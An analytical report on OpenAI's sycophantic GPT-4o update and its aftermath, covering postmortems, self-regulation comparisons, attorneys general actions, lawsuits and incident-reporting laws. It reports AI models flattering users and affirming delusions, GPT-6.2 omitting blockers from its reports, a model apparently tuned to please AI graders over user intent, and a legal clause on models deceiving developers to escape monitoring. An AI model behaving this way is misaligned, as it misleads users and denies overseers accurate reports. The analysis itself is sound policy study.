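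OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published on 17 November, reported that the next release did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour, which it calls "blocker deception". OpenAI released the models anyway and added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions.

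That decision may have been reasonable. The fault was narrower than GPT-6.1 Astra's, OpenAI had a partial remedy, and it told users about the problem, as it had promised to do for incremental updates. But the two decisions together show that OpenAI does not automatically stop a launch when a model becomes less honest. Outsiders can't tell when it would stop one, or whether it would apply the same standard to flattery.

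### The target for daily users

Five months after OpenAI promised to give the model's behaviour more weight when metrics were favourable, the memo accompanying Turley's "Code Orange" message set a target of 5 per cent more daily users. The target broke none of the eleven promises, because OpenAI had never said it would stop trying to increase usage. A company can attract more users by making its product faster or more accurate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries did not report that OpenAI relaxed any safety test to reach the target.

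Turley described the safer chatbot's failure to connect with users as part of the problem, and managers who think that way will be tempted to move the model back towards what users liked before. The growth target had a number and a deadline, but OpenAI's promises about behaviour had neither. Staff can therefore clearly tell if they are falling behind on growth, but they have no equally clear way to tell if a model has become too flattering.

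The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could choose a personality, including "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This carried out a plan from OpenAI's first post, but letting users choose does not solve the problem by itself. Someone who wants constant praise may choose the personality most likely to provide it, and may also be the person most at risk.

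OpenAI measured GPT-5's improved sycophancy scores before it used feedback from GPT-4o's admirers to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the outside tests from October 2025 also came before those models. Researchers would need to repeat the website tests on later versions to find out whether the added warmth brought back some of the flattery.

By late 2026, criticism of OpenAI's models had moved away from excessive charm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra very intelligent but poor at working out what users wanted. He thought it was very good at producing work that an AI grader would score highly, whether or not it matched the user's intent. If he is right, the model has learned to win approval from AI graders rather than users, which OpenAI's tests for flattery would not necessarily catch.

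Mowshowitz also quotes Altman, who wrote at the launch that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" and would prioritise this in upcoming releases. Those releases could be a harder test of the 2025 promises than GPT-6.1 Astra was, because users are likely to complain about an agent that oversteps its authority but may give high ratings to one that flatters them.

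## Whether candour weakens or strengthens outside oversight

Outsiders cannot check most of what OpenAI promised about its internal decisions, so officials who read the second post in May 2025 had to decide how far to trust the company. They could treat the post as a reason to leave OpenAI alone or as a lead to investigate. Regulators of factories and airlines have faced similar choices, and three arguments about candour apply to OpenAI too. The first is that a detailed postmortem makes a fault look repaired, so fewer people ask for rules. The second is that officials who keep relying on companies' accounts gradually stop investigating for themselves. The third is that a postmortem strengthens oversight by giving officials information they would not otherwise have.

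### The arguments, premise by premise

The reassurance argument runs like this:

1. People demand rules when they think a problem is serious and nobody is fixing it.
2. A detailed, self-critical postmortem makes the fault look understood and repaired.
3. Most readers cannot test the repair, so they judge it by how convincing the account is.
4. Officials are less likely to act when they feel reassured themselves or when voters and campaigners press them less.

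If all this is true, a company can lower the chance of regulation by explaining a failure well, whether or not it has fixed it. Neil Malhotra, a Stanford political economist, makes a general version of this argument in an article from the university's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019). He suggests that companies may do more than the law requires to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that they are dealing with a problem and that strict rules are unnecessary. He was not discussing OpenAI.

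The argument that candour weakens oversight assumes that the postmortem reassured people, which is doubtful in OpenAI's case. Someone who had seen only the comic screenshots might have been more worried after reading the second post's admissions about testing. Willison found the post far more reassuring than Mowshowitz did.

The habit argument is about officials, and it works slowly:

1. Officials have less access to a model, and usually less technical knowledge of it, than the company that built it.
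2. The company's account arrives quickly and costs them nothing, so they start from it.
3. The account includes judgements about what the fault was, what caused it and what remedy is enough. Officials who adopt the account tend to adopt those judgements too.
4. After several such episodes, officials expect the company to investigate itself, and they have not built the means to do it for themselves.

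Candour could weaken oversight even if officials stay interested. A legislator could be alarmed by the April update, call a hearing, and spend most of it on thumbs-up ratings because that was the one training change OpenAI described in any detail. But a single postmortem cannot create a habit of relying on the company's account, so the events of May 2025 could at most have started one. Repeated postmortems might instead make officials more critical, since those who had read several would have a better idea of what the next one left out.

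The evidence argument starts from the same ignorance but reaches a different conclusion:

1. Outsiders often fail to oversee a company because they do not know what happened inside it.
2. A postmortem gives them facts, admissions and promises that the company cannot easily take back.
3. Some official has the legal power to use this material and wants to.
4. The account helps officials more by what it includes than it misleads them by what it omits.

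OpenAI's second post contained material of each kind. For example, an investigator who read about the testers' unease would know to ask for their notes. Georgetown's technologists based their list of open questions partly on what OpenAI disclosed.

The effect of candour on oversight then depends on whether anyone has the power to act on it. An official without that power can quote an admission in a speech but cannot make the company produce the documents behind it. The second post also left out relevant facts, so an investigator who relied on it alone would not have known to ask about HH's return rates or the Slack channel.

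All three arguments can be partly right about the same postmortem. It may calm most voters while also giving a state attorney general's lawyers their strongest evidence. The dispute is about which effect is larger, and that may change over time because an admission can remain on the company's website after readers' relief has faded.

### When disclosure pays

A company deciding whether to publish faces a simpler question. If it cares only about regulation and lawsuits, disclosure pays when

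(p₀ − p₁) × C > D + L

where p₀ is the chance of costly regulation if the company stays silent, p₁ is the chance if it publishes, C is what the regulation would cost the company, D is the cost of disclosing, and L is the added legal exposure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that stays silent faces a 30 per cent chance of a rule that would cost it $400 million, and that a good postmortem lowers the chance to 25 per cent. That reduction is worth $20 million. Publishing costs $3 million in staff time and embarrassment. The admissions also raise the chance of losing a $250 million lawsuit by 2 percentage points, which adds an expected cost of $5 million. The company should publish, because the expected benefit of $20 million exceeds the total cost of $8 million.

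If people have been seriously hurt and the lawsuit is for $1 billion, the same 2 percentage points cost $20 million instead of $5 million. Disclosure then costs $23 million in all, so the company should stay silent. Silence becomes the better choice once the lawsuit reaches $850 million, even though the postmortem is no less reassuring than before.

If the evidence argument is right, publishing may raise the chance of regulation. In that case, the left side of the formula is negative, and a company would publish only for reasons the formula leaves out, such as keeping the trust of its users and staff. L would also be smaller if the company expected the story to come out anyway, for example through a court obtaining the records or employees describing them to a newspaper, because L counts only the exposure that publishing adds.

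Critics can also affect how likely regulation is. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, presents a mathematical model of the contest between companies, activists and a regulator. In the model, a company facing a regulator restrains itself to pre-empt public rules, while activists start and continue boycotts to make those rules more likely. A good postmortem might therefore lower the chance of regulation only for a few weeks, until critics had gone through it.

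A company can also make this calculation separately for each fact. Admitting that it had no test for sycophancy is fairly safe, because it can promise to add one. Admitting that users returned more often to the flattering version would reassure nobody and might help a plaintiff argue that the company put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's second post disclosed the lack of a test and omitted the return rates, which is consistent with this calculation. That does not show that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way, since the post's writers may not have thought the return rates important. But officials who depend on voluntary disclosure should expect it to be least complete on facts that would matter in court.

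This is a problem for the evidence argument. Each time officials use a company's admissions against it, other companies have reason to raise their estimate of L and disclose less. Candour might help oversight the first time and then become rarer, unless the law requires disclosure or protects people who disclose.

### Whether voluntary action reduces demand for rules

The most direct evidence for the reassurance argument comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

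Officials responded like everyone else, which is striking because one might expect them to be harder to reassure. But the experiments measured what people wanted after learning about a programme, not what a legislature did a year later with lawsuits and news reports in front of it. The companies in the experiments were also promising restraint, whereas OpenAI was explaining a failure. A promise made alongside an admission of failure could have a different effect, because the admission might make the promise more believable or remind people why they were worried.

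OpenAI also acted alone. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* distinguishes the depth of voluntary measures (how much companies commit to) from their breadth (how many companies take part). OpenAI's eleven promises had some depth but no breadth, since they bound none of its competitors. A legislator worried about chatbots in general could believe everything in the second post and still want a law. OpenAI's posts therefore probably reassured people less than an industry-wide programme would have.

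Voluntary action could even increase support for rules. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, weighed that possibility against the reassurance argument in two studies of practices such as cage-free egg production. Support might grow because a law looks less drastic when companies already do what it would require. After OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, it could hardly argue that such tests were impossible.

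### Whether companies keep promises that nobody enforces

Reassurance does little harm if companies keep their promises. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a good test of whether they do because, like OpenAI's plan, it had no outside enforcement. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched it in October 1989, after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Favourable public opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

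Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes specified the procedures companies should have but not the results they should achieve. Members assessed their own progress each year and submitted the findings with their chief executive's signature. The association did not require outside verification and had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

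King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2.

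That does not prove membership made companies worse; the safer conclusion is that joining did not make them clean up faster. In a separate comparison of emissions relative to similar facilities, members again improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier.

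As one explanation, King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outsiders' attention towards companies that had not joined, which then improved under the pressure, while members were partly shielded from it. This fits the reassurance argument well. King and Lenox also say such programmes could be a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike.

This partly applies to OpenAI. Its promises, like the codes, were mostly about procedures, and they set no limit on how much a model could flatter users. But poor performers in Responsible Care could hide behind their competitors' good reputation, while OpenAI made its promises in its own name and would clearly be to blame for breaking them. King and Lenox could check the chemical companies only because the law required factories to report their emissions, and there was no comparable public record of how often ChatGPT flattered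 its users.

They contrast Responsible Care with a programme run by US nuclear power companies, which was backed by a strong regulator. Twice, the industry's association chose to show its own assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The evidence argument depends on this kind of frank internal account reaching someone with the power to act on it. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes draw on the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaigners, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

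Studies of individual facilities give a more hopeful picture of disclosure. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep a commitment to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. A voluntary promise may be more sincere than one made mainly to end a threat, but regular inspection helps companies keep both.

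Some regulators reward candour directly. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, companies that disclose their own violations can receive lighter penalties (Toffel 2008, *Coerced Confessions*). *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011) found that firms which disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved their compliance and environmental performance. Toffel and Short judged that these firms had deserved the relief. An earlier version of the study also found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of such facilities, but the evidence for both the improvement and the reduced scrutiny was strong only for facilities with clean past records.

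So officials are sometimes right to relax after a company confesses. But these regulators already had a legal standard, powers of inspection and a record of each facility's past conduct, and could use that record to tell which confessions to trust. Officials had no history of regulatory inspections of ChatGPT's personality. OpenAI had volunteered its promises, which is a good sign according to Short and Toffel's findings, but it was not under the close and regular surveillance that made such promises more reliable.

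### How aviation separates candour from punishment

US aviation has combined voluntary reporting with a powerful regulator for half a century. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine them or suspend their licences. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved and publishes findings from the reports. The system has received more than 1.5 million reports since it opened in April 1976, according to the pilot-training site Boldmethod.

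The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives people who file safety reports limited protection from punishment. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the regulator learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and find that the person broke the rules. But it waives the fine or suspension if the person filed a report within ten days, had no violation on record for the previous five years, and had acted inadvertently, with no crime, accident or lack of competence involved.

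In the earlier formula, the FAA has made L very small for honest mistakes while keeping its power to enforce the rules. No law shielded the admissions in OpenAI's posts, and no independent body received the underlying facts or could ask for more. The posts did have one advantage over a NASA report, because anyone could read them and know which company they concerned. The aviation system shows that candour and enforcement can coexist under rules designed for both, but it gives little reason to expect the same result from voluntary blog posts without such rules.

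Aviation also offers a warning from a different programme, in which airlines report their own violations directly to the FAA. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told an FAA inspector that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks in the bodies of 46 aircraft. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008), the inspector should have made sure the airline grounded them, but he instead encouraged it to file a formal self-disclosure, which would spare it any penalty. The aircraft made 1,451 more flights over eight days, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. Southwest later found cracks in five of them.

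The FAA had accepted several earlier disclosures from Southwest about missed safety directives without confirming that the airline had fixed the underlying problem. Southwest violated four directives eight times between December 2006 and the inspector general's report in June 2008. One inspector could both accept and close a disclosure without a manager's review, and the FAA had not examined the airline's system for complying with such directives since 1999. Two other FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, and one of them lost his oversight duties for five months after an unsubstantiated anonymous complaint.

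This resembles what the habit argument describes. The regulator had experts, legal powers and a rule requiring a proper remedy, yet it came to accept the company's assurance that all was well. Officials dealing with OpenAI had far less to work with, so they might accept a company's account even more readily. But Southwest is only one case, investigators examined it because it had gone badly wrong, and the inspector's personal conduct partly explains it. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General recommended that a second official review each disclosure and that inspectors verify the remedy. It did not propose abolishing self-disclosure.

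### What officials would do if each argument were right

After May 2025, the three arguments lead to different expectations about what officials would do:

| Argument | In the first months | Over the next year or two | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | Ask little about the April update, or lose interest after reading the posts | Drop or soften proposals on chatbot behaviour, pointing to companies' own fixes | Officials investigate or pass strict rules despite the posts |
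| Habit | Ask OpenAI to explain itself and accept the explanation | Request more company accounts without testing models or examining internal records | Officials run their own tests, demand records or reject a company's diagnosis |
| Evidence | Quote the posts in letters and demands for documents | Pursue the records the posts revealed, turn promises into legal duties and punish companies that break them | Officials ignore the posts or rely entirely on other sources |

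The timing of official action would not be enough to show how OpenAI's candour affected oversight. Officials might act because of a death, a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation, and might have done so even if OpenAI had published nothing. Such action would show that the posts had not reassured them enough to prevent it, but it would support the evidence argument only if officials used what OpenAI had disclosed. Inaction would be just as ambiguous, since legislators also ignore many problems that no company has explained. It would be better to compare this case with similar faults that a company said little about. If officials pursued those faults harder, candour probably had a calming effect.

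A law requiring companies to publish accounts of their failures would fit the habit argument if officials only filed the accounts. It would fit the evidence argument if officials could also demand the underlying records, test the model themselves and penalise a company for a false or incomplete account.

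## What attorneys general, courts and legislators did with OpenAI's account

Seven months after OpenAI published its second post, a large group of US attorneys general cited it in a warning to the company and its competitors. Attorneys general are the chief legal officers of states and territories, and they can usually sue companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. Two earlier official actions had involved OpenAI, but both were more about children than flattery.

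In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies about chatbots that held sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). The attorneys general cited internal Meta documents that allowed the company's assistants to flirt with children as young as eight.

On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they test chatbots before and after release, and how they limit harm to children and teenagers. OpenAI's second post had covered some of the same topics, but this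 time the FTC chose the questions.

Neither action was a response to the rollback itself. Regulators often keep investigations confidential until they sue or someone talks to a reporter, so it is impossible to tell from the public record whether any of them questioned OpenAI that summer about the April update.

### The letter of December 2025

On 9 December, 42 attorneys general (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists signatories from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, is not listed. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, said he expected his colleagues to stay active and defend the states' right to fill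 an "inexcusable federal vacuum".

The attorneys general took much of their definition of sycophancy from OpenAI's two posts without crediting the company. They described it partly as producing "overly flattering or agreeable" responses, a phrase from the first post, and then repeated the second post's list of other harms, from validating doubts to reinforcing negative emotions, in the same order. Later in the letter, they cited the second post for the claims that rewarding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can make a model more sycophantic, and that developers admit this can raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

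The attorneys general made OpenAI's account broader and more certain. OpenAI had described one update to one model and said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the problem. The attorneys general wrote about what happens when any developer gives human feedback too much influence, and they attributed an admission to "GenAI developers" in general but cited only OpenAI for it. Their warning to 12 other companies was therefore based partly on OpenAI's admission. The general claim also has independent support from Sharma and colleagues' study of people's ratings, which the attorneys general cited.

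The officials also copied the phrase "in ways that were not intended" from OpenAI's second post and used it to end their definition. The phrase helps OpenAI because, read strictly, it would exclude flattery that a company had designed, which is what Florida and several private plaintiffs allege. It is the clearest sign in the letter that officials had adopted the company's diagnosis, as one would expect from the habit argument.

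They relied much less on OpenAI for their remedies. The table compares some of the letter's 16 demands with what OpenAI had promised in May.

| Subject | OpenAI's promise in May | The attorneys general's demand in December |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Make sycophancy evaluations part of deployment | Test for sycophancy before release, and commit to publishing safety results before rollout |
| Explaining faults | Explain the known limitations of updates | Keep a public log of incidents, and publish the specific changes made to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations |
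| Telling users | Announce updates proactively | Directly notify people who may have received harmful answers |
| Launch decisions | Weigh test results and staff's judgement | Separate safety decisions from efforts to raise revenue, and name the executives responsible |
| Outside checks | No promise | Allow independent audits that regulators can review, and let outsiders test models before release |
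| Withdrawing a model | No promise | Use documented recall procedures |

Under the demands in the second row, every company would be expected to do routinely what OpenAI did voluntarily after the rollback. The last three go further, because they are based on the idea that a company should not be the only judge of its own product. The attorneys general wanted academics and civil society groups to be able to publish their findings without the company's approval. They also asked companies to judge staff and leaders partly on safety, "instead of just user growth or revenue".

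That last demand is close to the central issue in the dispute over HH, but the attorneys general could not have drawn it from OpenAI's posts, which never mentioned the effect on return rates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had reported that effect the month before. The attorneys general cited some of Hill's earlier articles about users' delusions, but not that investigation.

If OpenAI had followed these demands in April 2025, it would have had to test HH for sycophancy and make a named executive accountable for the release. Afterwards it would have had to notify the people who had used HH, which could have meant sending hundreds of millions of messages. A general notice might have done little for someone who had already acted on the model's advice, but OpenAI could have singled out people who had asked about medication or mental health. The attorneys general also wanted protection for employees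 who raise concerns. If the Times's sources are right, HH's testers already had a Slack channel for discussing their concerns, but it did not stop the launch.

In their letter, the attorneys general defined a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead. That definition is too broad, since it would cover a wrong date as well as encouragement of a psychotic belief. They also asked for "reasonable and appropriate" tests without saying how much flattery would be too much, and OpenAI's promises didn't specify this either.

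### From a letter to a subpoena

In their letter, the attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) added that the companies should arrange meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The letter warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking state law, but it could not force anyone to hand over documents.

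OpenAI received a subpoena on 12 June 2026. It came from the office of New York's attorney general, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal's list of the subpoena's subjects, which included advertising, "user engagement and retention", health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and "model sycophancy".

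Reports differ on how many states were behind the multistate probe of OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, and eWeek, in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, both give the number as 42, and eWeek identifies the group as the one that had sent the December letter. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) mentions only "several states". OpenAI said it was cooperating "constructively".

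The combination of subjects matters more than the number of states, because investigators who ask about both retention and sycophancy could obtain the internal records that would resolve much of the dispute over HH. The published list does not show whether they asked about the April update by name or how far back their questions went.

The attorneys general may have started from OpenAI's account, but six months after borrowing the company's definition, at least some of them were using legal powers to investigate the facts behind that account.

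### What Florida and eight other states allege

By then Florida had already sued. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in state court on 1 June, accuses OpenAI and Altman personally of unfair and deceptive practices and of creating a public nuisance. No court has yet tested these allegations.

Florida calls sycophancy a "feature" that OpenAI rolled out in 2025 and designed to draw users into ever deeper conversations. This contradicts Turley's claim that it was a bug. Florida cites as support a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions and a count of answers doesn't show what the designers wanted.

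Florida also quotes OpenAI's first post. The state alleges that five people, including Adam Raine, used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", and says OpenAI has since admitted that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was explaining the update of late April 2025, which reached most users two weeks after Raine died. Its sentence is not an admission about earlier versions, so his family would need other evidence to prove that those versions flattered him, which they may still be able to do.

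Florida does not cite the second post in its factual allegations, though OpenAI made the more damaging admission there, that it had launched the update despite its testers' unease. To argue that OpenAI rushed its safety checks, Florida relies on reports about GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. Those reports may be true, but they concern a different decision, made almost a year earlier.

Still, the complaint shows why published admissions are useful to officials. Florida says it bases its allegations about the defendants' public statements on "personal knowledge" and all its other allegations on "information and belief", meaning it has reason to think they are true but does not know directly. A company's own posts can be among the firmest evidence a plaintiff has before it obtains any internal records.

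On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Five of them had signed the December letter. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that it reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, and some want limits on self-improving models.

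Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so the suits are not the result of eight independent investigations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that, besides sycophancy, the states accuse OpenAI of letting AI agents hack other companies. This suggests that the suits would have gone ahead in some form without the April update.

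OpenAI answered that it had built protections for young users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, not just one company. Fortune noted that all the incidents in the suits might have happened before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states replied that it was far from clear that the current version was any safer.

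OpenAI's promises could also matter in deception suits like Arizona's. The state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, described the suit in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* as a case about deception over ChatGPT's safety. Consumer-protection cases often depend on differences between what a company tells the public and what it does. If OpenAI had promised to test every launch for sycophancy and then secretly stopped, a state could argue that the promise had misled people. But most of the eleven promises were vague, which makes it harder to prove that OpenAI broke them.

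### How private plaintiffs use the posts

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers at Edelson PC allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. They call this the "predictable result of deliberate design choices". To support their claim that GPT-4o was built to flatter, they quote two sentences from OpenAI's first post, including its admission that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time".

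The Raines' quotation has the same problem with dates as Florida's. Adam Raine could have used the March 27 update for about the last two weeks of his life, but he died before the April 25 update. His conversations about suicide began months before either one. Altman's comment about "the last couple of" updates is therefore better evidence for the Raines than the post they quote, though it doesn't cover the versions Adam used in 2024.

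Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* for Michael Lines contains the same mismatch. Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, attempted suicide on 28 March 2025, the day after OpenAI released GG. His lawyers allege that GPT-4o spent weeks affirming his belief that he was Jesus Christ. They quote the first post as an admission about GPT-4o, almost as if OpenAI were describing those conversations.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian, came to believe during long conversations with ChatGPT that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that this happened over three weeks in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. Brooks's lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) that OpenAI knowingly designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". They also write that what happened to him was "not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case", which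 is almost identical to a line in the Raines' complaint.

Florida's complaint includes an analysis of Brooks's ChatGPT logs by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had criticised the April launch. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent. If these figures are right, withdrawing HH did not stop GPT-4o from heavily flattering a user within weeks, though one extreme case cannot show how the restored model treated most people.

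None of the three cases depends on the four days when HH was ChatGPT's default. The posts help the plaintiffs mainly because OpenAI called its own product "sycophantic" and named a training practice that could cause sycophancy. The claim that this led to a particular death or breakdown comes from the plaintiffs, who will have to prove it.

Plaintiffs have also used OpenAI's later disclosures. On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI published a post about a weakness in its safeguards during long conversations. The family's lawyers treat the post as proof that OpenAI had known of the weakness and hidden it. The post shows that OpenAI had learned of it "over time", but not when it first knew.

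The Raines' lawyers also base an argument on the GPT-5 system card. They say GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but only 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns. They conclude that OpenAI's earlier tests had hidden the danger. The figures suggest that the earlier tests were inadequate, but outsiders know this only because OpenAI improved its tests and published the results.

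Lines's lawyers also used OpenAI's estimate of how many people show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but miscalculated it as about 800,000 instead of 560,000. The correct number is still very large, but the error is a reason to check facts taken from complaints.

### Whether the evidence rules punish candour

Plaintiffs can use OpenAI's posts as evidence against it. Courts normally restrict hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they say is true, but under the federal and California rules, a party's own statement is generally admissible against that party. OpenAI therefore cannot keep its posts from a jury merely because no one made the statements under oath.

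The statement must still be relevant. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it has little bearing on conversations in March because it concerns an update released on 25 April, and a judge might agree or leave the question to the jury. The posts fit Brooks's case better because he used ChatGPT just after OpenAI described the danger. His lawyers could cite the posts to show that the company knew its model could validate doubts and harm people's mental health.

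Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence or a product defect. The rule exists partly so that companies do not leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it will look like an admission of fault. A plaintiff can still use the measure for other purposes, such as showing that a fix was feasible if the company denies it.

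California's similar rule on later repairs is narrower. It covers negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that it does not apply to strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Raines and Lines both make strict-liability and negligence claims in California's courts, so a judge could let jurors consider a later fix when deciding whether GPT-4o was defective but tell them to ignore it when deciding whether OpenAI was negligent.

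Plaintiffs' lawyers have used OpenAI's later fixes against it in opposing ways. After an October 2025 update, ChatGPT declined when Lines asked it to play the part of God. His lawyers allege that this abrupt change shows OpenAI "had the tools" to prevent his delusions all along, though it may show only that OpenAI had them by October. The Raines' lawyers, by contrast, dismiss later safeguards as cosmetic.

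Several federal courts have held that an investigation or report after an accident is not itself a safety measure, so Rule 407 does not exclude it. If a court took that view of the second post, OpenAI might be able to exclude some evidence of the changes it made, but not its account of overruling the testers. A cautious company lawyer might then advise fixing the fault and saying as little as possible about why it happened.

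That is a drawback of candour, but silence has legal risks too. The Raines allege that OpenAI failed to warn users of known dangers. A company that had published an honest warning would be better able to defend itself against that claim from anyone who started using the product afterwards. OpenAI kept publishing safety figures after families began suing, but the lawsuits may still have affected what it disclosed, since nobody outside the company knows what its lawyers advised it to leave out.

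Congress has removed part of this conflict in aviation, but no similar law protected OpenAI's posts. People suing for damages after a crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, though they can prove the underlying facts in other ways.

### Whether OpenAI would have to report the April update today

Legislators have since required AI companies to report some failures. None of the three sets of rules below applied in April 2025, but the table applies them to that month's facts to show whether they would cover a similar update now. The last row adds the attorneys general's demand, which is not law.

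| Rule | Would it cover the April update? | Who would receive the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Almost certainly not | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Only if the company linked it to serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health |
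| The attorneys general's letter | Yes | The public | The company's own published timeline, with 24 hours suggested for high-risk outputs |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
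- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The April update does not fit any of these. Nobody stole GPT-4o's weights, and OpenAI kept enough control to withdraw the model within days. HH misled its users rather than OpenAI. Anyone who called unintended flattery a loss of control would also have to show that it had caused death or bodily injury.

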